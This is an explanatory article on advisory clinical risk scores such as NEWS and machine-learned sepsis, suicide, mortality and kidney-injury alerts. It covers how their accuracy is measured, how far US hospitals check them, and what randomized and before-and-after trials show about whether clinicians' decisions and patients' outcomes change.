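# How advisory risk scores shape clinical decisions

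## What a prognostic score is and what "advisory" means

A prognostic score is an estimate, based on a patient's data, of the chance of a future outcome such as death, admission to intensive care or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Clinicians once worked out these scores on paper. Many hospitals now calculate them inside the electronic health record and show them to nurses and doctors as decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a specific patient while they work. The scores are advisory, which means that a clinician may lawfully disregard them and remains the one who decides on treatment. How much control the clinician has in practice depends on what happens between the calculation and the treatment.

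### From the record to the bedside

The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, can be worked out by hand. The Royal College of Physicians launched it in 2012 to replace the many different scores in use across Britain's National Health Service, and *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current version. A nurse measures the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, and notes whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. The nurse gives each measurement a number of points, from 0 if it is normal to 3 if it is very abnormal.

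A fully alert patient (0 points) might breathe 22 times a minute (2), with an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). No single reading is alarming, but the total is 7.

A score of 7 is a threshold at which staff are supposed to change their response. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 0 to 4 calls for a response from the ward's own staff, 5 or 6 for an urgent response, and 7 or more for an urgent or emergency response by a team with critical care skills. A 3 on any one measurement calls for urgent review on the ward even when the total is low. Under the College's companion chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the registered nurse "must assess the patient" at a total of 1 to 4 and then "decides" whether to monitor more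 often or call for help. At 5 or more, the nurse must immediately inform the medical team and request an urgent assessment. So the nurse uses judgement at low scores but must call for help at higher ones, and whoever answers the call chooses the treatment. Hospitals also write their own versions. Under NNUH's *Critical Illness Risk Assessment Tool*, a guideline from a hospital in Norwich, staff record the score in an electronic ward system, and any total of 1 or more starts the response.

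A score can reach staff in several ways. It may appear in a column of the patient list, where staff see it only if they look. It may also trigger an alert, a message the software sends when the score crosses a threshold. An alert is interruptive if the clinician has to answer it before continuing other work. An assistive display shows only the risk, while a directive display also recommends an action. The clinician then examines the patient, orders tests, starts treatment, or does nothing. The score can affect the outcome only through that response, and a failure at any step can prevent it from doing so. *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models* (Hu, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of what clinicians in acute neurology think of such tools. In one, doctors at two Ugandan hospitals who tried a risk calculator for brain injury reported trouble delivering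 the care that should follow the prognosis.

*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an early warning score, which is a number, from an early warning system, which is the number plus the rules for responding to it. This overview of 21 systematic reviews found that the scores predict short-term death moderately well to well, but that the effect of the systems on patients remains uncertain.

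A machine-learned score reaches clinicians in the same way but is built differently. An algorithm fits the weights to the records of past patients, instead of a committee assigning points. It can use laboratory results, diagnoses, drugs and trends over time as well as vital signs. The result is usually a probability, which the software can recalculate whenever new data arrive. The distinction from older methods isn't sharp, because statisticians have long used regression to fit weights to data.

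A NEWS differs from a machine-learned score in two ways that matter to clinicians. First, a nurse can add up a NEWS again at the bedside and see that the breathing rate accounts for most of it, which nobody can do with a hundred weighted inputs. Second, a NEWS is a points total rather than a percentage, so a reader needs outside data to know what risk a 7 implies. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) provides such data from 361,927 visits to a Rome emergency department between 2015 and 2024. Of the patients who scored 7 or more on arrival, 11.6% died or entered intensive care within 24 hours. A machine-learned score of 12% can be read directly as a risk only if the model's percentages are accurate.

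### How to measure whether a score is right

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who went on to have the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends on the outcome and the period as well as the score. Pospíšil and colleagues report that, in emergency departments, NEWS has an AUC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours and 0.77 for death at any time during the hospital stay.

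An accurate risk score must predict the right probabilities as well as rank patients correctly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe. The change would ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it had a very good AUC of 0.91, but the number with cancer was 23% higher than the model predicted. Statisticians can often correct such an error by recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities without changing the ranking.

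Once a hospital chooses a threshold, three more measures apply. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the software sends an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it sends none. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Only positive predictive value describes a clinician's situation when an alert appears, because the clinician does not yet know whether the patient will have the outcome.

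Suppose a hospital applies a sepsis score to 1,000 patients, 70 of whom will develop sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%.

| | Will develop sepsis | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 56 | about 140 | about 196 |
| No alert | 14 | about 790 | about 804 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of roughly 196 alerts, 56 are correct, which is 29%. The reason is that healthy patients outnumber septic ones by 13 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy produces more alerts than a high success rate among the sick. In general, with *p* for the share of patients who will have the outcome:

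positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If the same score ran on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, its positive predictive value would fall to about 5%. Where 200 in 1,000 do, it would rise to 57%. Both figures depend on sensitivity and specificity staying the same. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that sensitivity is calculated only among patients with the outcome and specificity only among those without it, so neither changes if only the ratio between the two groups changes. Real wards usually differ in other ways too, which can change both measures.

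Raising the threshold makes alerts more trustworthy but misses more patients. The increase in missed patients can be large when the outcome is rare, as in the Rome data, where it occurred in 1.17% of visits.

| Rule for calling a patient high-risk (Bonadia and colleagues) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 2 or more | 88.6% | 64.4% | 2.9% |
| NEWS of 4 or more | 68.5% | 84.6% | 5.0% |
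| NEWS of 7 or more | 36.3% | 96.7% | 11.6% |
| NEWS of 11 or more | 8.5% | 99.7% | 28.2% |
| Triage nurse's top category | 59.5% | 96.5% | 16.7% |

In the last row, the nurses' "emergency" category included 60% of the patients who soon died or needed intensive care, compared with 36% for a NEWS of 7 at almost the same specificity. Of the five points scores that Bonadia and colleagues tested, only one matched the nurses on AUC (0.875 against 0.872), and the other four did worse. These results call for some caution because they come from one hospital with specially certified triage nurses. The nurse's category also helps determine how fast a doctor sees the patient, which may itself affect who reaches intensive care within a day. Still, the clinician who receives a score often knows something that the score leaves out, such as how the patient looks.

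How many false alerts are too many is a medical question that cannot be answered with an AUC. Van Calster and colleagues weigh the harm of an unnecessary intervention against the benefit of a useful one. A doctor who would accept nine unnecessary interventions for each useful one should act at a risk of 10%, and one who would accept only three for every two useful ones should wait until the risk reaches 40%. A measure called net benefit uses the same ratio. It weights the number of false alerts by *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold risk, and subtracts the result from the number of true alerts.

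In the sepsis example, if the alert prompts a bedside review, and nine unnecessary reviews are acceptable for finding one septic patient, the net benefit is 56 − 140/9, or about 40 per 1,000 patients. Reviewing all 1,000 would give 70 − 930/9, or about minus 33, so the alert is well worth using. If it prompts a riskier treatment, for which doctors would tolerate only three needless courses for every two useful ones, the net benefit is 56 − 140 × 2/3, or about minus 37, and the hospital would do better to switch the alert off. The same score can therefore be useful if clinicians respond by examining the patient and harmful if they respond by starting treatment.

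### How many hospitals use scores, and how many check them

The best national counts come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their technology each year with federal funding. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive models in their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. In these surveys, "predictive AI" includes older statistical scores as well as machine-learned models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports from the 2024 answers that 52% of hospitals had a machine-learned model in the record and another 16% had only models of other types.

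Hospitals use predictive models mainly for prognosis. Among the hospitals with models in 2024, about nine in ten used them to predict risks for inpatients, such as sepsis or falls, and 87% used them to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Fewer than half used them to recommend treatments. Their use for billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61% of these hospitals in one year.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the newest figures, from the 2025 survey. About 69% of hospitals used predictive models of some kind, and 57% had them inside the record. Of all hospitals, 70% used AI to predict inpatient risks, 59% to identify high-risk outpatients and 41% to recommend treatments. The 70% can exceed the 69% because the question about uses went to every hospital with any AI, including AI that generates text.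 The drop from 71% to 57% does not show that use declined, because the 2025 questionnaire had separate questions about tools inside and outside the record and the analysts used a different base.

The positive predictive value depends on a hospital's own patients, so hospitals need to check a model locally even when the vendor supplies accuracy figures. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least a few of them for accuracy on local data, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias, such as more frequent false alerts for patients of one race. Fewer had tested all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias), and 58% monitored all or most of them after launch. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical figures, but they come from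 the same survey responses, so the agreement confirms the calculations and not the responses themselves. Everson and colleagues, who also counted hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record, found that 47% tested for accuracy, tested for bias and monitored after launch for most or all of their models, while 33% did none of the three for most or all of their models.

Hospitals with the fewest resources check their models least. Among hospitals with models, 41% of independent ones had tested all or most of them for accuracy and 31% for bias, compared with 76% and 62% of those that belong to a larger system. Expertise probably explains part of this gap. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, an account of research on the 2023 survey, reports that hospitals that build their own models evaluate them more often.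 But the most common supplier is the company that sells the hospital's record system, and 80% of hospitals using models in 2024 got models from it.

If anything, these numbers overstate how much hospitals check their models. About half of hospitals responded, and the person answering was typically the chief information officer, who may not know what happened to each model. Among respondents, 15% said they did not know about accuracy checks and 21% did not know about bias checks. A hospital that once calculated a sensitivity and did nothing with it counts the same as one that moved its threshold as a result. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) repeats the questions about local checks and also asks what share of tools let end users see how developers built and tested them. Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers to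 either. The question about end users matters because a nurse who doesn't know how often an alert is wrong has little basis for doubting one.

### Three things "advisory" can mean

Calling a score "advisory" may mean only that the clinician is legally free to disagree with it. Regulators and courts define that freedom in their own ways, and the formal right to disagree is rarely disputed.

"Advisory" may also mean that the clinician can disagree in practice. To do so, the clinician needs time to examine the patient, information beyond what went into the score, some idea of the score's error rate, and an employer who does not punish disagreement. Being legally free to disagree does not guarantee any of these. Clinicians are divided about how scores affect their independence. In six of the 15 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, they valued the reassurance a model gave to their own judgement,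 and in three they felt that it reduced their autonomy. In an American study, staff discussing a tool for children with head injuries were unsure what repercussions they would face if they did not follow it. Most of these opinions are about tools that the researchers did not observe in use, so they are better evidence of what clinicians expect than of what they do.

The most demanding meaning of "advisory" is that clinicians do disagree with the score when it is wrong. In the sepsis example, the score errs about 154 times in 1,000 patients, giving 140 false alerts and missing 14 septic patients. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 71% of the time but would lose all 56 useful warnings. A doctor who dismissed half the alerts at random would reject 70 false ones and 28 true ones. Either could cite a high rate of disagreement as proof of independence, but neither would have distinguished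 false alerts from true ones. To find out whether human judgement adds anything, a researcher has to compare how often clinicians reject false alerts with how often they reject true ones.

The 14 silent cases are harder still, because the clinician has no message to reject and must notice the illness unprompted. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself, makes that less likely. The researchers in Rome calculated their scores separately from the nurses' judgements, so their results show that nurses can judge well at triage, but not whether they would still do so if they saw the score first.

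## What trials find when clinicians are shown a score

To find out whether a score changes treatment or helps patients, researchers show it to some clinicians, withhold it from others who treat similar patients, and compare the two groups' decisions and their patients' outcomes. Studies of the score's accuracy cannot answer these questions. Researchers test few models this way. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) explain that large trials cost too much to run on every model.

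### A percentage alone and a percentage with a recommendation

A trial at the university hospital in Utrecht tested a model that estimates a patient's risk of nausea or vomiting after surgery from seven facts, including age, sex, smoking and the type of operation. The researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who together treated about 12,000 patients, either to see each patient's estimated risk on screen during the operation or to work as usual. They randomized doctors instead of patients because a doctor who sees the score for some patients may get better at guessing it for others. The doctors who saw the score still decided for themselves how many preventive drugs to use.

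The anaesthetists who saw the score gave about twice as many preventive drugs as their colleagues and matched the number more closely to the patient's risk, but their patients hardly benefited. Within 24 hours of surgery, 41% had nausea or vomiting or needed a drug for it, compared with 43% in the other group. Even this small difference may not be due to the score, because the first group's average predicted risk was lower to begin with, at 37% compared with 39%.

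Several things could explain why giving more drugs did not reduce nausea. The model ranked patients only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.68. Doctors rarely gave more than two drugs, even to high-risk patients who may have needed more. Doctors who were not shown the score already gave more drugs to higher-risk patients. The drugs may also work less well in ordinary patients than in the trials that showed they were effective. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they had tested the model, the doctors' decisions and the drugs together.

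Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues then tested a directive display, which showed a treatment recommendation with the risk. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compared 1,483 surgical inpatients in the same hospital before and after the recommendations were added. After the change, anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more preventive drugs, and this time nausea fell. The odds ratio was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.83, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well). If 43% of patients would otherwise have had nausea, as in the trial's usual-care group, that means a fall to about 31%.

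The second design is weaker because the comparison patients came from an earlier period. The trial randomly assigned anaesthetists to see the score or not, and both groups worked in the same months, so a new drug protocol or a change of staff would have affected both. A before-and-after study mixes the effect of the software with the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The trial itself was an obvious possible influence in Utrecht, because 34 of the 42 attending anaesthetists in the second study had taken part in it and received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more regardless of what the screen showed.

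Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation was the likely cause, because prescribing and nausea both changed most in high-risk patients. Doctors following risk-based advice would probably produce this pattern, but so would doctors who had just read that high-risk patients were getting too few drugs.

The size of the improvement is another reason for caution. Earlier research suggests that each preventive drug lowers the risk of nausea by 25 to 30%. An average of half a drug more per patient should therefore lower the rate from 43% to about 37%, but the trial found 31%. The confidence interval includes 37%, so the result is consistent with the earlier research, but the recommendation may have reduced nausea by less than the main result suggests.

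In interviews and a survey, the anaesthetists explained why a percentage alone is hard to use. They usually relied on intuition to make decisions about nausea, and other problems could matter more to them during an operation. A doctor who saw a high risk still had to weigh it against facts outside the model, such as planned opioid use or the chance that one of the anti-nausea drugs would disturb the patient's heart rhythm. A recommendation saves the doctor some of the effort of weighing these facts.

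Advice does not always change decisions. In *Impact of a non-return-to-work prognostic model (WORRK) on allocation to rehabilitation*, Plomb-Holmes, Hilfiker and colleagues (2018) studied a model that estimates the chance that someone with an orthopaedic injury will not return to work. Their Swiss clinic sorts patients into three programmes. Two provide 16 to 18 hours of therapy a week for about five weeks. The third, the evaluation pathway, provides 12 to 14 hours a week for about three weeks and aims mainly to establish what the patient can still do. Nurses calculated the score for all 280 patients, and doctors saw it for a randomly chosen 141. Written guidance suggested considering the evaluation pathway at a risk of 50% and called it probably the most suitable choice above 70%.

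Doctors sent 14.2% of patients to the evaluation pathway when they saw the score and 10.8% when they did not. Chance could easily explain the difference (the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.70 to 2.46). The figures were 19.1% and 12.2% with patients who switched programmes later included, and chance could also explain that difference. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, so it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

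Still, it seems clear that the doctors did not simply follow the guidance. The average score was 61% with a standard deviation of 19 points, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about three in ten patients were above 70%. The doctors who saw the score initially sent about half that share of patients to the pathway. Two of the four clinicians who answered a survey thought the evaluation pathway put patients at a disadvantage. It is not surprising that doctors accepted the advice in Utrecht, which was to give some patients another drug, more readily than the advice in Switzerland, which was to give some patients less therapy because of a forecast.

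### Pop-ups and passive displays

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of getting clinicians to read a risk score at neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The model uses a patient's health record to estimate the chance that they will attempt suicide within 30 days. These clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, so the score was meant to prompt clinicians to ask the patients for whom the question seemed most needed.

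Whenever the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to a pop-up or a passive display. In 289 visits, a pop-up window opened on the clinician's screen. In 307 visits, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the same window opened only if the clinician moved the cursor over them. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the passive display.

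Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 121 pop-up visits, but only 63 of these led to a documented assessment. That was 22% of all pop-up visits, still well above the 4% for the passive display. In the same clinics a year earlier, with neither display, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The passive display therefore appeared no better than no display, although this comparison is again between two periods.

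The trial was too small to show whether the extra assessments prevented any suicides. Neither group had a recorded suicide attempt within 30 days. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so if the predictions were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would be expected to attempt suicide within a month. Some attempts may be missing from the hospital's records, and the assessments may have prevented a few, but most patients had no documented assessment. The model probably overstated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin, and a pop-up draws attention to an estimate whether or not it is accurate.

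Clinicians dismiss many of the alerts that interrupt them and may pay less attention to later ones. In this trial, only 8% of the clinics' 7,732 visits reached the model's threshold, which limited the interruptions. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger test in three health systems, which compares usual suicide prevention with care that also uses a risk model.

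### Mortality predictions for cancer doctors

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that aimed to increase the number of serious illness conversations in oncology. In these conversations, a clinician and a patient discuss the prognosis and what matters most to the patient. A model predicted each patient's chance of dying within 180 days. Each week, clinicians received an email showing how many of these conversations they had held and how they compared with colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risks, all at least 10%. Clinicians who had not opted out also received a text reminder on the morning of the visit.

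The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually receives the intervention, in random order. Nine clinics, in eight groups, began with usual care, and two groups switched to the intervention every four weeks. Clinicians recorded a conversation in 3.6% of high-risk patients' visits before the switch and 15.2% after it.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 20,506 patients at the clinics over 40 weeks. The effect lasted, with clinicians recording conversations in 13.5% of high-risk visits during the intervention, compared with 3.4% under usual care, though most high-risk visits still included no recorded conversation. Conversations also became more common with patients whom the model had not flagged, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits, perhaps because the doctors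 had got used to thinking about prognosis. The model did pick out the right group, as 35% of the high-risk patients had died by the end of the study, compared with 3% of the others.

The evidence on treatment is harder to interpret. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Doctors generally regard such late treatment as a sign of poor care because it has little time to help. The researchers found no change in the share who died in hospital, went to intensive care in their last month or entered a hospice.

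The chemotherapy result is not strong evidence. It is based on 24 patients who had late treatment under usual care and 72 who had it during the intervention. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.70, but the published ratio, adjusted for clinic and period, is 0.25, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. No clinics remained under usual care after week 17, so for most of the 40 weeks the comparison is close to a before-and-after one. Data collection also ran until April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting cancer care. Among patients who died after the model had flagged them, the rate of late treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be chance.

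No group of oncologists in this trial saw the predictions alone, so the trial cannot show whether the score, the peer comparison or the text messages made the difference. A later trial at the same institution, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), partly separates these effects. All 163 participating clinicians received reminder texts about high-risk patients. Some clinicians were randomly assigned to also receive weekly peer comparisons, and some of the 4,450 patients were randomly assigned to receive a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation.

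| Added to the text reminders (Takvorian and colleagues) | Patients with a recorded conversation within 6 months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
| Peer comparison for clinicians | 11.5% |
| Questionnaire for patients | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

Peer comparison added almost nothing by itself, which suggests that the list of names and the reminders produced most of the effect in the first trial. Combining both additions produced a small gain that was barely statistically significant. Takvorian and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in referrals to palliative care or in aggressive treatment near death.

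### An accurate alert that did not help

In all of these trials, an inaccurate prediction could explain a disappointing outcome. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial where that explanation does not apply, because the alert detects a condition the patient already has. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of kidney function. The alert, tested at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System, appears once creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, has risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past week. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients in the trial turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors. The trial is therefore a good test of whether a correct message leads to better care, though it gives no evidence about forecasts.

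There was reason to expect an alert for acute kidney injury to help, because fewer than half of patients with the condition have it noted in their record, and doctors often omit basic steps such as a urine test. The software randomly assigned each patient to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opened the record, and a median of seven clinicians saw it per patient. Clinicians could use it to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and to open a menu of tests. It did not recommend a treatment or identify drugs that might be harming the kidneys.

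Clinicians responded slightly to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without. They called in kidney specialists equally often in both groups. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so a large benefit is very unlikely.

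The result that attracted the most concern comes from the two hospitals, out of six, that do not train junior doctors. Subtracting their figures from the totals gives the figures for the four teaching hospitals.

| Deaths within 14 days (Wilson and colleagues) | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All six hospitals | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
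| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |

In the two non-teaching hospitals, patients with alerts were 1.82 times as likely to die as those receiving usual care (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). Wilson and colleagues give several reasons to take this result seriously. If alerts had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a thousand (P = 0.003). The researchers had planned to compare hospitals before they switched on alerts at either of these two. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of such patients at these hospitals died, the same as in the usual-care group, so that group's death rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for differences between the patients still left a relative risk of 1.58.

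However, the researchers had planned to compare six hospitals, and split them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six. Multiplying the P value by 15, a crude correction for that many choices, gives 0.045. That is weak evidence, though the correction is probably too harsh, because teaching status is a natural way to divide hospitals.

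The researchers also looked for a mechanism but found none. Extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. The researchers suggest that alerts may distract staff from more important work or push doctors to act when nothing is needed, but they have no direct evidence for either.

The results from the teaching hospitals are another reason to doubt that alerts caused the extra deaths in the non-teaching hospitals. If patients in the alert group had died at the usual-care rate, there would have been about 27 fewer deaths in the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 more in the teaching hospitals. Anyone who concludes that alerts killed 27 people in the non-teaching hospitals would have to at least consider that they saved 27 in the teaching hospitals. The apparent benefit is easier to attribute to chance, because those deaths are spread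 over many more patients, but both figures come from subgroups of a trial in which equal shares of patients died with and without alerts.

The subgroup result justifies another trial and closer monitoring at small hospitals, but it does not establish that kidney alerts cause deaths. Wilson and colleagues call it hypothesis generating, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Later research has not settled whether alerts cause deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, which pools the available studies, finds that alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths by 10% and that patients with alerts received more dialysis.

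More specific advice may work better. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) describes the Yale team's next randomized trial, which had more than 5,000 participants and tested alerts for patients taking drugs that could worsen kidney injury. Doctors stopped those drugs more often. Outcomes improved in one subgroup, but that result calls for as much caution as the poor results from the non-teaching hospitals.

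### Randomized trials of sepsis and deterioration warnings

The best evidence that warnings can save lives comes from studies of sepsis and of patients who deteriorate on the ward. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies in which clinicians saw an AI system's output while they could still act on it. Six concern sepsis, deterioration or the risk of death.

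| Study (from Taj and colleagues) | What researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Thai emergency department, 574 patients | Randomized by shift: machine-learned or rule-based sepsis alert | Antibiotics within an hour for 68.4% and 60.1% |
| American emergency department, 598 patients | Randomized by patient: sepsis flag plus message to a pharmacist, or usual care | Antibiotics after 2.3 and 3.0 hours; 24.1 and 22.5 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 |
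| Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial, 15,965 patients | Randomized by patient: warning of high risk of death, or usual care | 3.6% and 4.3% dead within 90 days |
| Advance Alert Monitor, 43,949 hospital stays | Not randomized: hospitals already using the system and hospitals still waiting for it | Risk of death within 30 days 16% lower |
| COMPOSER, 6,217 patients | Not randomized: before and after | Deaths in hospital down 1.9 percentage points |
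| TREWS, 6,877 patients | Not randomized: alerts confirmed within 3 hours and other alerts | Deaths in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower |

The Thai trial compared two kinds of alert, so it cannot show what an alert adds to having none. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* notes that the median time to antibiotics was 46 minutes with the new alert and 50 with the old, which was not a significant difference. Most patients in both groups were already getting antibiotics within the hour, and the new alert seems to have helped mainly those who would otherwise have received them slightly later. The small American trial found an increase in days alive and out of hospital, but it tested the score together with a message that prompted a pharmacist to work on the antibiotics.

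The Taiwanese trial used a model that estimates the risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The responsible doctor received a report and a warning. The difference in deaths was about one per 140 patients, mainly among those with a high-risk electrocardiogram, whose risk of death fell by 31%. This too is a subgroup result, but it is much more reliable than the split between Yale's hospitals. The researchers had specified the subgroup in advance, the result agrees with that of the whole trial, and these are the patients for whom a warning should matter most.

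A similar trial in Taiwan tested an alert, also based on the electrocardiogram, that flagged patients whose hearts were probably already pumping weakly. According to Taj and colleagues, doctors diagnosed the condition more often with the alert (1.5% of patients compared with 1.1%), but 30-day mortality did not differ. Taj and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias, partly because its researchers had changed the definition of the main outcome.

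A larger test took place in Saudi Arabia. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes the design of the trial, called SCREEN. In 45 wards across five hospitals, software at first calculated a sepsis alert without displaying it. Every two months, five more wards, in random order, began to see the alert. In the results, published in 2024 and covering about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the visible alert, after adjustment. The alert was a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness, so a warning does not need machine learning to be useful. The 15% figure depends on adjusting for changes over time, in a period when some of the wards were taking patients with COVID-19.

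The CONCERN trial, reported in 2025, randomized 74 hospital units in two American health systems and covered about 61,000 hospital stays. Its score is based on patterns in nurses' record-keeping. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check vital signs more often and write more comments, and the model uses both as signs of risk. Doctors and nurses see the result as a green, yellow or red mark in the patient's record. In units that had the score, the risk of death was about 36% lower and unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common. The increase in transfers is consistent with staff acting earlier on patients in trouble.

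A 36% reduction is very large for a coloured mark, and other hospitals may well see less. But the trial shows that a passive display can work in some settings, even though it failed at Vanderbilt. Ward staff look at the same patients' records many times a day and are already watching for deterioration, whereas a neurologist in a clinic sees the patient once, usually about something else. Taj and colleagues count only one randomized trial that found fewer deaths, but their nine studies include neither SCREEN nor CONCERN, so their summary of the mortality evidence is too pessimistic.

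### Before-and-after results, and quick and slow answers

The non-randomized studies of sepsis and deterioration report more lives saved than the randomized trials do, and hospitals often cite them. Their designs vary in how well they rule out other explanations.

Advance Alert Monitor calculated a risk every hour, and specially trained nurses in a remote centre reviewed the high scores and contacted the hospital's emergency team where necessary. Its evaluation has the best safeguard of the three in the table because the 19 hospitals started at different times. Researchers could therefore compare patients at hospitals that had the system with patients who reached the same score at hospitals still waiting for it. Both groups were in the same health system during the same rollout. However, the order was not random, and the hospitals that went first may have had better computer systems or more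 emergency staff.

COMPOSER is a deep learning model that alerts emergency nurses to sepsis. Its evaluators had no comparison hospitals, so they used data from before the model was introduced to project how many patients would have died without it, adjusting for season, patient numbers and how ill the patients were. They then compared this projection with the actual number of deaths. Any other improvement in sepsis care that began at about the same time would look like an effect of the model.

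The size of the effect is questionable here too. The share of patients who received the full bundle, the set of tests and treatments that guidelines recommend for sepsis, rose by 5.0 percentage points, while deaths fell by 1.9. If the extra bundles caused the whole fall in deaths, they saved almost two in five of the additional patients who received them, which is hard to believe. Earlier antibiotics for other patients, or causes unconnected with the model, could explain some of the fall. The true fall may also have been smaller, since the confidence interval extends down to 0.3 points. However, antibiotics came sooner only when the nurse answered the alert by indicating that they would notify the doctor immediately, which supports a real effect.

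The study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has the most widely cited result and the weakest design. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and asked clinicians to confirm or reject each sepsis alert. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours died less often than the others. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* reports that their median time to a first antibiotic order was also 1.85 hours shorter.

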